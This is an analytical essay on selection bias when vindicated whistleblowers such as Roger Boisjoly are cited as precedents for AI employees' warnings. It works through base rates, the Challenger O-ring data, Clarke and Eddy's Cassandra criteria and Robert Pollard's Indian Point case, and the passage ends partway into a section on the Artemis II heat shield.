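# Selection bias in citing vindicated whistleblowers as precedents for AI warnings

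## Background: the familiar precedents and the problem with choosing them by outcome

Supporters of employees who warn about their own artificial intelligence (AI) companies often compare them to earlier whistleblowers who turned out to be right. The comparison is appealing because few outsiders can check what happens inside an AI company. But people remember those earlier whistleblowers because their warnings came true, so a list of them cannot show how often such warnings come true.

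In this report, an insider is someone with first-hand knowledge of a technology from working for its maker, operator or regulator. A defector is an insider who resigns or publicly breaks with the organisation over a danger. A warning is vindicated if the harm it described occurs or an inquiry confirms the fault it described. The second condition matters because an engineer can be right that a seal is defective even if no rocket explodes. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that good evidence later shows was absent or far smaller than claimed.

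### Who cites whom

On 4 June 2024, a group of AI employees published an open letter about their companies. The same day, in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton described a pattern in which technology companies hire idealistic safety staff and then gradually defund their teams, until some of the staff speak out. "At Meta, this process gave us the whistleblower Frances Haugen," he wrote, referring to the Facebook employee who had leaked internal documents about the platform's harms. His later examples were Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had fired, and then the staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

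Shortly after the letter appeared, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented Haugen, told Gazetteer SF that he was now representing 15 former OpenAI employees so that they could "identify risks that are not being appropriately dealt with".

Legislators have used social media in the same way. At a Senate hearing with AI insiders on 17 September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal feared that "we'll make the same mistake we did with social media" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). Senator Josh Hawley gave a reason to trust the witnesses that did not depend on precedent: they had less of a "vested interest in painting that rosy picture" than the executives who had testified earlier. At a later hearing, four years after Haugen came forward, Blumenthal drew on the tobacco industry, which he had sued as attorney general of Connecticut. He told two former Meta researchers: "The parallel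 is indisputable. We had a whistleblower there, we have whistleblowers here" (Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Whistleblower Hearing*). His remarks concerned children's safety on Meta's platforms, so they applied the tobacco precedent to a related issue and did not directly endorse anyone at an AI laboratory.

Insiders look for precedents too. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, later wrote that he used to imagine himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s and liked to think he would have "joined the ranks of Joseph Rotblat", who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb. Rotblat is an odd precedent for a warning because he resigned over whether the work was still justified, and no later event could prove that judgment right or wrong in the way an explosion can prove an engineer's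 warning right. Zoë Hitzig, another OpenAI researcher, compared the company to Facebook when she resigned in February 2026 with a New York Times essay titled, according to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

Campaigners prefer precedents from aviation. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) uses two Boeing whistleblowers, John Barnett and Joshua Dean, both now dead, as its case study. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI site by a former spacecraft test engineer, draws lessons for AI developers from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, including the engineers' unsuccessful request for a delay.

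Some of these people are asking for protection and others for belief, and the two requests need different evidence. Wilson and colleagues use Barnett mainly to show that the system for handling retaliation claims is slow. The government investigation that his complaint triggered took nearly four years. Their argument is sound even if most people who complain are mistaken, because a regulator wants to hear the complaints and sort them. Blumenthal's praise of his witnesses as "truth-tellers" in "a long line" is closer to a reason for believing them, and for that purpose the choice of examples matters.

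### Boisjoly, the General Electric engineers and Wigand

Three older cases make up the usual canon, though nobody quoted above mentions any of them by name.

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, he wrote a memo about hot gas leaking past the rubber O-rings in the booster joints. He warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026).

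On 2 February 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from positions of responsibility in General Electric's nuclear energy division and went public with safety problems at American nuclear plants. News reports named them again in 2011, during the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

Jeffrey Wigand ran research and development at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson until it fired him in March 1993. WeMoral's *Jeffrey Wigand* reports that he told the television programme *60 Minutes* on 4 February 1996 that the company had added ammonia and other compounds to its tobacco to strengthen the effect of nicotine. He often appears on popular lists of whistleblowers, such as Fortune's (2019).

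These three cases involve different acts. Boisjoly warned his own managers of a future harm, which then occurred. Wigand reported what a company was already doing, which documents could confirm or refute. Only the General Electric engineers gave up their jobs to warn the public of future accidents, which is what most of the AI defectors have done.

### The AI warnings, 2024 to 2026

The open letter of June 2024 grew out of a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May, news broke that the company was pressing departing employees to sign sweeping promises not to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had refused to sign. Gazetteer SF reported that he put the equity at stake at about $1.7 million. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*,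 a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, gives a figure of nearly $2 million.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six withheld their names. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They added that ordinary whistleblower law was no help because it covers illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that concerned them. They asked for the freedom to warn but gave few particular warnings. The letter still had some effect on policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites it, and Bullock and Arnold trace a bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to the same controversy. They also note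 that the bill would probably not cover reports of "highly speculative future harms".

Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AI with general human-level abilities, left OpenAI in October 2024. He hoped to be more persuasive from outside, because people often dismiss claims about AI "as hype when they come from industry" (Fortune, 2024). Steven Adler announced his exit from OpenAI in January 2025, writing on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic left with the words "The world is in peril". CNN (2026) described a wave of researchers and executives sounding the alarm as they left, of which this departure was part.

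By then the concern had spread well beyond the people resigning. In July 2026, employees published a letter asking for the means to slow automated AI development, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that it had 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two of his colleagues backed him publicly while keeping their jobs, so they were insiders but not defectors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

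### What a list of vindicated warnings leaves out

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they ended, and then drawing conclusions about how such cases usually end. Suppose, for example, that 200 insiders warn of a serious danger in their industries, and that ten turn out to be right and the rest wrong. If journalists and film-makers tell only the stories of the ten, anyone who looks at the well-known cases will find that every insider was right.

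If we sort all the cases by whether an insider warned and whether the danger was real, we can see what is missing. The numbers in the bottom row are also invented.

| | Danger real | No serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| Insider warned | 10 vindicated warnings | 190 false alarms |
| No insider warned | 10 missed dangers | 1,710 quiet, safe cases |

Several quantities follow from the table.

- Precision is the share of all warnings that proved right: 10 out of 200, or 5%.
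- Sensitivity is the share of all real dangers about which an insider warned beforehand: 10 out of 20, or 50%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of all cases without a serious danger in which an insider warned anyway: 190 out of 1,900, or 10%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases, warned about or not, in which the danger was real: 20 out of 1,920, or about 1%.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a warning it equals sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 50% over 10%, or 5.

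In this example, 5% precision is a poor reason to ignore insiders. A warning raises the chance of a real danger from about 1% to 5%, and if the danger is a meltdown, a 5% chance is well worth an inspection.

Suppose the ten celebrated whistleblowers and all the other numbers stay the same, but there are 190 instead of 1,710 quiet, safe cases, the kind nobody writes books about. The false alarm rate rises to 50%, the same as the sensitivity, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1. A warning then carries no information, because 5% of cases are dangerous both overall and among those with a warning.

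Investigators who start from disasters and look back for warnings use only the left-hand column. If they include every disaster, even those that nobody foresaw, they can estimate sensitivity. They cannot estimate the false alarm rate, because both numbers it requires are in the right-hand column. A list of vindicated whistleblowers covers only the top left cell. It omits missed dangers as well as false alarms, so it cannot be used to estimate sensitivity either.

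False alarms drop out of the record because no one investigates them. A presidential commission examined the history of the O-rings after the Challenger disaster, but a memo worrying about a part that kept working gets no such inquiry. Saunders's essay includes one false alarm that did stay in the record. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and calculations before the first test showed that it would not. Saunders draws a lesson about standards of evidence from this episode, but he uses Rotblat as his model of conduct.

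Research on AI whistleblowing has the same gap. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. They concede that every person in the sample "tipped successfully", and they cite the political scientist Barbara Geddes on the error of "selecting for the dependent variable". Random sampling does not correct this error, because the lists themselves consist of successes. Their ideal dataset would add tips that had no effect and wrongdoing that nobody reported, but it would still contain no false alarms, because both additions assume that there was wrongdoing. This limit is tolerable in a study of why people come forward. It matters more for their recommendation that an AI whistleblower office have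 enough staff to sift its tips, since the number of staff needed depends on how many tips are mistaken.

Other counts in the debate also cover only successes. Bullock and Arnold mention that the US securities regulator has paid awards to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012, but they don't say how many people sent in tips. AIWI introduces its case studies with two laws that one insider's testimony shaped and a recall of 2 million vehicles that another's reports contributed to.

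The right-hand column is hard to fill. A warning that leads to successful precautions looks mistaken afterwards because the harm never came, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Newton acknowledged that warning of a scenario "that never unfolded" can make reporters like him look foolish.

### Hindsight and the choice of comparison

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge a single case, even one chosen fairly. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as having been more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, in experiments that Maria Konnikova describes in Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*. He gave people 150-word accounts of historical or clinical events with four possible outcomes. Some also read a sentence stating which outcome had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely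 each outcome had been, as if they didn't know the ending. Those who had read the extra sentence rated the stated outcome as more likely and judged the details that pointed towards it as more relevant. Telling them to disregard what they knew made no difference.

In another study, Fischhoff asked people to predict events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher odds than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower odds to events they believed had not.

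Anyone who reads Boisjoly's memo today knows the outcome, as Fischhoff's informed group did. Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* (2012) describes him as the man who "foresaw" the loss of the shuttle. His managers in 1985 had to read the memo without knowing the outcome, after flights on which the seals had leaked and the crew had returned safely. The Nixon result suggests that the bias also works in the other direction, making a warning that came to nothing seem sillier in retrospect than it did at the time.

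A fairer test begins with a reference class, a group of past cases used to judge how a new case is likely to turn out. We must be able to say who belongs to the class before we know the outcomes. "Employees who resigned over a danger" and "workers who sent a safety complaint to a regulator" both meet this requirement, though there is no reason to expect the same precision from both. "Engineers who foresaw a disaster" does not, because it includes only people who turned out to be right. Coxon belongs with the General Electric engineers in the group of employees who resigned. He would also belong in a narrower group of experts who predicted a catastrophe from a technology that nobody had yet built. That group excludes Boisjoly, who warned about a leaking joint on a rocket already in service.

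## The case for citing insiders who were proved right

Outsiders are rarely the first to see a technical danger. In June 1985, the best evidence that the space shuttle's booster seals were burning was in Utah, where Morton Thiokol's staff took the used rockets apart. Journalists and members of Congress could not examine it. An insider who reports such a danger is one of the few people in a position to know about it, and if we dismiss the report, we have only the company's account.

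Insiders also risk their money and careers when they speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity worth 85% of his family's net worth when he left OpenAI, according to AIWI. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases, received about £10,000 in compensation and remains unemployed. Few people would risk such losses for a claim they did not believe, so the risk deters liars and attention-seekers, but it does not deter people who are sincere and mistaken. The risk also varies widely. Shane Jones still works at Microsoft after telling a regulator and the Senate about violent images from one of its AI products. Anonymous sources, who now come forward more often than named ones, lose little unless their employer identifies them.

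The precedents also suggest that an organisation's reassurances can be unreliable. When an employee raises an alarm, the company can reply that its managers investigated and its experts were satisfied. NASA's top officials could have said this in good faith before the Challenger disaster, but their assurance would have been worthless, because managers had overruled the experts and nobody had told the top officials. Anyone assessing a warning from inside an AI company should therefore be slow to treat the company's reassurances as evidence against it.

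### What a single case can prove

People who cite precedents may be claiming only that an insider's warning can be right even though the organisation ignores it. A single well-documented case proves this, however many other warnings were false alarms.

Or they may be claiming that such warnings are usually right, which is a claim about precision. If we know of ten vindicated warnings and there are F false alarms, precision is 10/(10 + F). That is 100% with no false alarms, 50% with ten, and 0.1% with 9,990. An eleventh famous case would barely narrow this range.

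Showing that an organisation can suppress a true warning is still worthwhile, because it refutes the argument that the company would have acted if the danger were real. It is also enough to support campaigners who ask only that whistleblowers be protected. We can learn from a well-documented case how the organisation came to suppress the warning, then look for the same steps elsewhere.

### The Challenger launch decision

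Challenger is the best precedent for this purpose because the people who had argued about the launch testified about it in detail within a month of the accident.

Each booster rocket arrived at the launch site in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The pressure of ignition bent the metal and widened the gap in the joint, so the rubber had to spring back and fill it within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiff, and Boisjoly compared relying on it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

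NASA's engineers worried about the joint before Thiokol did, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission). A January 1978 memo from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". In June 1984, on a call that included Boisjoly, Marshall told Thiokol that the design needed changes. Thiokol's engineers decided they could not agree that a change was mandatory.

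Boisjoly's concern grew after the flight of 24 January 1985, which launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far. Hot gas had got past the first ring in a joint and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol then compressed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart, roughly as the joint would move. At 100°F, the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol estimated that the backup ring had only a slight chance of sealing once a third of a second had passed. Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 said that if the first ring in one of these joints failed, it was "a jump ball" whether the backup would hold.

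On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at the next morning's launch. The Rogers Commission used participants' testimony to reconstruct what happened next. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, called the engineers together, and that evening they put their case to NASA by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, because nobody had experience of flying below that temperature.

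Participants in the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He testified that he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, thought Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it.

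Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

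Lund later said he had ended up trying to prove the rocket would not work, when a contractor normally had to prove that it would. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer".

The objections then went no further up the chain of command. Marshall's director heard at five the next morning that some people at Thiokol had been worried and that the matter was resolved. Four other senior officials, including the launch director, told Rogers that they had known nothing of the objections. The commission concluded that they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

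The disaster vindicated Boisjoly's warning, as did the Rogers Commission, which traced the accident to the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster. But the outcome was partly luck. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly that he could not have proved the seals would fail, "because five of them didn't". If the remaining joint had held too, hardly anyone would have heard of the warning.

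The testimony also suggests that there were many similar arguments that nobody remembers. Hardy thought the discussion resembled those "on many flight readiness issues on many previous occasions". Boisjoly said managers at the companies where he had worked overruled engineers "from time to time", and he accepted their right to do so. Most of those disputes presumably ended without a disaster.

### The flights that managers left out

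The discussion of temperature that night contained a statistical error. Managers compared only the seven earlier flights on which the O-rings had suffered "thermal distress", the Rogers Commission's term for erosion, leaking gas or excessive heating. Launch temperatures for these flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and the damage showed no clear trend with temperature. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Commission that the data had looked inconclusive because the second-worst leak in an O-ring joint had come at about the highest launch temperature.

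The managers had left out every flight on which the seals came back undamaged. The Rogers Commission put those flights back in:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

The managers considered only the first column of counts, which lists damage on four cold flights and three warm ones. Those counts alone seem to show no pattern. Adding the undamaged flights reveals that every cold launch had damaged seals and most warm launches did not.

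If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all show damage would be about 1 in 300. There are 10,626 ways to choose four flights from 24, and in 35 of them all four come from the seven damaged flights. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew its dividing line after seeing the results. But a different line gives a similar result. In findings excerpted by the Los Angeles Times (1986), the commission divided launches at 61°F and counted damage on four of the 21 warmer ones and on every colder one.

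Cherry writes in *Challenger*, a teaching handout from the University of Waterloo, that flights without damage were left out because people thought they contributed no information about the effect of temperature. NASA also placed little value on statistics. Its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said "Statistics don't count for anything" in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

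The managers who assessed Challenger's O-rings selected on the outcome, which hid a real danger. Citing Challenger to show that insiders are usually right repeats their mistake, because a list of vindicated whistleblowers is also selected on the outcome and can make warnings look more reliable than they are.

A complete plot of the earlier launches would not have proved that the Challenger launch would end in disaster, because they all took place at 53°F to 81°F and this one was planned for 31°F. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls that step an "enormous extrapolation". The plot would still have given the engineers some of the evidence that their critics wanted, but they did not present the full comparison and argued from stiff rubber and black grease. An insider can therefore be right about a danger without being able to quantify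 it when challenged. This is a reason to be patient with AI insiders who can't quantify the dangers they warn about, but not a reason to believe them, because people who are wrong usually can't produce the numbers either.

### Clarke and Eddy's search for Cassandras

In *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), Richard A. Clarke and R.P. Eddy wanted to predict which warnings would prove right. The subtitle refers to the Trojan princess whom the gods cursed to see the future and never be believed. Kirkus Reviews' review of the book notes that Clarke himself advised three presidents on counterterrorism and that officials repeatedly ignored his warnings about al-Qaeda.

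Clarke says in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that the book began with the question of how often investigators find, after a disaster, that an expert saw it coming. Its cases include a diplomat who predicted the rise of ISIS and a seismologist who warned of the Fukushima meltdown. Ivor van Heerden, a scientist at Louisiana State University, had concluded that New Orleans's levees could not withstand a storm like Hurricane Katrina. Harry Markopolos went to the US securities regulator six times with evidence that Bernie Madoff's fund was a fraud, and the stock analyst Meredith Whitney downgraded Citigroup before its near-collapse in 2008. Several of these people studied the danger from outside the organisation responsible, so they were experts but not insiders in the sense used here.

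From these cases the authors derived a "Cassandra Coefficient", which Clarke described to Big Think. It has four parts:

- **The person warning.** A Cassandra is a recognised expert who works from data, has typically never predicted a disaster before and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Such people are often anxious and can be off-putting.
- **The decision-makers.** They may lack the training to understand the warning or have an agenda that it would disrupt. Sometimes it is unclear who has the power to act.
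- **The issue.** People find a warning hard to accept if the danger is complex, has never happened before, sounds ridiculous or would require enormous changes.
- **The critics.** The authors ask whether critics dispute the data or simply reject the warning. They also ask whether anyone is paying the critics.

Most of these criteria help explain why people ignore a warning, and they also apply to mistaken warnings. Someone who is wrong can also have an abrasive manner, a complicated theory and an audience with other plans. Fewer criteria bear on whether a warning is true: the person giving it has expertise and data, has not raised earlier alarms, and faces critics who have no answer to the data.

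A collection of vindicated cases gives only half of a likelihood ratio. Clarke told Big Think that the Cassandras he and Eddy knew about "all had the same type of criticism", such as that they were obsessive or full of doom and gloom. That gives an estimate of how often people who are right attract such criticism, but to learn anything from the criticism, we would also need to know how often people who are wrong attract it.

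The book then applied the template to warnings that were still unresolved, on subjects including asteroid impacts, gene editing, faster sea-level rise and artificial intelligence. Its potential Cassandra on AI was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued, from an independent research institute, that an AI far more intelligent than people could take over the world. In *The Penn Gazette*, Clarke described the living experts in the book as "very likely to be right". That claim about how often such experts are right rests on cases chosen because the warning came true. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader, illustrated the problem in a comment below the article, saying he could start a blog for every major city, predict a severe downturn in each, be right about a few and still deserve to be ignored.

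Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, tried the method in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*. He began with Madoff, a case the book counts as a success. He rated the person warning high, the decision-makers moderate, and both the issue and the critics low. He concluded that the template would have led him to give warnings about Madoff a fairly low priority. He expected the authors to dispute some of his ratings, but that is also a weakness, since a test that depends so heavily on who applies it cannot sort warnings well.

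McCluskey had a different objection to the Citigroup case, which was that thousands of people as competent as Whitney warn about particular companies to attract attention or move the market. He ignores most of them because he sees too little difference between the warnings that prove right and the ones that prove wrong. He gives no count, so this is an experienced investor's judgement rather than a measurement. But he has money at stake in telling good warnings from bad, and he did not believe that the authors had found anything special about Whitney's. The comparison applies less well to someone who gives up valuable equity to warn about an AI company, because market commentators often hope to profit from their warnings.

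McCluskey also started to apply the criteria to al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, underdiagnosed thyroid disease, the shortage of internet addresses and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, a hoax about water. He gave up on detailed analyses when he found himself answering each with "a firm 'maybe'", which suggests that the criteria could not distinguish real threats from a hoax.

McCluskey said he would expect experts to complain of poor preparation for pandemics however well or badly the authorities were doing. In the terms used earlier, such a complaint has a likelihood ratio close to 1. He thought the book portrayed Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but found a serious error in its account of expert opinion. The authors claimed that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years. McCluskey put the share at less than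 half and suspected that they had confused an intelligence explosion with the arrival of human-level AI.

According to McCluskey, the book gives a little attention to failed warnings, including the Y2K computer bug and the "population bomb", the prediction that famines would increase from the 1970s, but he could not tell how its advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes. Clarke and Eddy's main practical proposal is a National Warning Office in the White House, which would look for dangers that no other part of government is handling. This is easier to defend because it depends only on the claim about possibility. McCluskey doubted that the office would make much difference but considered it cheap enough to try.

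### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has published *Case Studies*, a collection of six named and sixteen anonymous precedents from the technology industry. The named cases are those of Frances Haugen, Timnit Gebru, Krupski, Jones, Kokotajlo and his fellow signatories, and Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China. According to AIWI, all six named cases "resulted in company impact".

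Much of this result comes from the definition of impact, which includes increased public or regulatory scrutiny as well as product changes and greater openness. AIWI works from public sources, so it can find only cases that have attracted some attention, and such cases already come close to meeting the definition.

AIWI set out to find every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and identified more than 70. It has so far published the 22 that concern AI safety or the companies building the most advanced systems, and says more will follow. It invited the whistleblowers to review and endorse the final versions, although some did not respond. It did not contact the companies. An employee who raised a concern, got no reaction and dropped the matter would not be among the 70, let alone the six.

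Even without these problems, six cases is a small sample. If someone had drawn the six at random and all had led to an impact, the true rate could still plausibly be as low as 61%, because at that rate six out of six would happen about one time in twenty.

Having an impact is also different from being right, since a mistaken accusation can trigger an investigation or embarrass a company into changing a policy. AIWI records each case's company, jurisdiction, year, reporting channel, outcome and support, but not whether anyone confirmed the claim. Some of the impacts are also modest or uncertain. Microsoft updated some safety features of the image generator that Jones complained about but kept it on the market. AIWI acknowledges that the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and later legislation is unknown.

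Like Wigand's disclosures, many of the anonymous reports describe what a company was already doing. One alleged that OpenAI had cut the safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Another concerned xAI, which filed no reports of child sexual abuse material with the US clearinghouse in 2024. If all these claims held up, we would have good reason to trust insiders about their employers' present conduct but would know little more about their ability to forecast a catastrophe.

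AIWI asks readers to share the collection with insiders who are deciding whether to speak, so that those insiders can see what others achieved and lost. They would also want to know how often a report changes nothing, but the report changed something in all six named cases.

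## Insiders whose warnings did not come true

Sceptics can point to other engineers who were as qualified and sincere as Boisjoly, some of whom gave up their jobs, but who warned of disasters that never came. These engineers are missing from lists of celebrated whistleblowers because nothing happened to make them famous. If expertise, sincerity and sacrifice are as common among people who were wrong as among people who were right, we cannot use these qualities to judge whether an AI insider's warning is true.

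Within three weeks in the winter of 1976, four nuclear engineers resigned over reactor safety and went public. Three worked for General Electric, and reporters recalled them during the Fukushima accident. The fourth, Robert Pollard, worked for the agency that licensed American reactors. He singled out the Indian Point plant in New York, which never had a comparable accident.

Collecting warnings that did not come true is also selection on the outcome, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often insiders are wrong. We can still check whether a warning was mistaken or the harm simply didn't happen.

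### Robert Pollard and Indian Point

Pollard was an electrical engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where he coordinated the licensing review of Indian Point 3, the newest of three reactors on the Hudson River north of New York City. He resigned on 13 January 1976. The NRC's *NRC Investigates Employee's Allegations* (1976) recounts that the agency's chairman learned of it a few minutes later from Mike Wallace of CBS, who was interviewing him on film. Time's *Weighing the Evidence* quoted Pollard as saying that poorly designed safeguards had made the plants "an accident waiting to happen".

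His written complaints were more specific than that phrase, which gives neither a date nor a probability. Pollard (1976), in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*, began with the pipes that pass through the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor. Federal rules required these pipes to have valves that stayed locked shut or closed automatically, unless someone could justify an exception. At Indian Point 3, many pipes had none of the permitted arrangements, and the company proposed having operators close some of the valves. Pollard asked the agency's specialists why they had accepted this. By his account, they knew the design did not meet the criteria, but other licensed plants had the same design and it was too late to require changes.

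Pollard's next complaint was about flooding. After an accident, water would collect inside the containment and could submerge valves that operators might need. Consolidated Edison, the company that built the plants, proposed raising a few of the valve motors above the expected waterline and writing new procedures for managing without the other valves. Pollard doubted that anyone had analysed the new procedures as thoroughly as the old ones, or checked that the raised motors could survive an earthquake. He called it "totally irresponsible" that Indian Point 2, which was already running, would apparently not change at all until it stopped to refuel, which the company had scheduled for April.

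He also worried about the flywheels on the pumps that circulated cooling water. If a pipe burst, water rushing out through a pump could spin it like a turbine until the flywheel broke apart. The fragments would carry enormous energy, and engineers could not easily predict where they would go.

Finally, Pollard criticised the wiring. Reactors have duplicate safety systems so that one can take over if the other fails, which works only if a single fire or fault cannot disable both. At Indian Point 2, the electric cables ran through a single tunnel, and Pollard thought that only "sheer good luck" would prevent a very serious accident if duplicate systems failed together. He quoted a 1970 agency document describing a subcommittee of its safety advisers as "appalled" by the plant's electrical design.

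A week after Pollard resigned, the NRC first responded that its staff had already examined and resolved every safety issue he had raised so far. It ordered two senior officials to investigate, one of them the director of the office where Pollard had worked. A special task group then re-examined his technical points. On 31 March, an NRC official told a congressman that the group had concluded that each subject had received "adequate consideration" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1976)). The agency reached the same conclusion about the General Electric engineers' concerns. It had also asked its independent safety advisers to look at Pollard's points.

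This conclusion doesn't show that Pollard was wrong. He had complained that his colleagues considered the valves, knew that they did not meet the criteria and approved them anyway, not that they had forgotten about them. He also disagreed with the agency about the burden of proof. He thought a regulator should let a plant run only when there is sound evidence that it is safe, rather than wait for the public to prove it dangerous.

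Charles Luce, Consolidated Edison's chairman, replied that the plant had operated for twelve years without harming the public. Most of that record came from Indian Point 1, the oldest reactor, which the NRC by then would not let run until the company completed safety improvements.

The other two reactors, Indian Point 2 and 3, never had the catastrophe Pollard feared. They ran for more than four decades after he resigned, closing on 30 April 2020 and 30 April 2021. That amounts to about 89 reactor-years, including maintenance shutdowns.

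How strongly this record counts against him depends on the risk he had in mind. The figures below are based on the assumption that the risk stayed the same every year.

| Assumed yearly risk of a major accident at each reactor | Chance of none in 89 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

If Pollard meant that an accident was likely within a few years, he was almost certainly wrong. If he meant a yearly risk of 1 in 100, which would be alarming so close to New York City, the plant's accident-free record until it closed is only weak evidence against him. That record is about 2.4 times more probable at a risk of 1 in 10,000 than at 1 in 100. Any safety improvements made after 1976 would weaken the evidence further, because the reactors that closed would have been safer than the ones he described.

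### Charles Camarda and the Artemis II heat shield

Camarda's warning is easier to assess because he attached a number to it, and the event he was worried about took place within days.

In late 2022, NASA's Artemis I mission sent the Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew. Orion's heat shield consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, which is designed to protect the capsule by charring and slowly burning away during re-entry. Instead, chunks broke off in more than 100 places, some leaving holes over an inch deep. New York Times reporter Kenneth Chang recounts in *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission* that the public did not see photographs of the damage until NASA's inspector general published them in May 2024.

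After a long investigation, NASA announced that gas generated inside Orion's heat shield had caused the damage. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, climbed out and then descended again. Gioino (2026), in *It's 13 minutes of things that have to go right*, explains that the heat produced gas inside the shield's Avcoat, while the outer layer hardened during the climb and trapped it. On the second descent, the pressure blew pieces off.

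By then the next capsule, Artemis II, already had a shield of the same design, and its Avcoat was even less permeable to gas. Replacing it would have delayed the mission by more than a year. NASA kept the shield and chose a steeper, shorter descent to leave less time for gas to build up. This made it harder to avoid bad weather, because Orion could now fly only 1,775 miles between entering the atmosphere and landing, compared with 4,800 nautical miles before.

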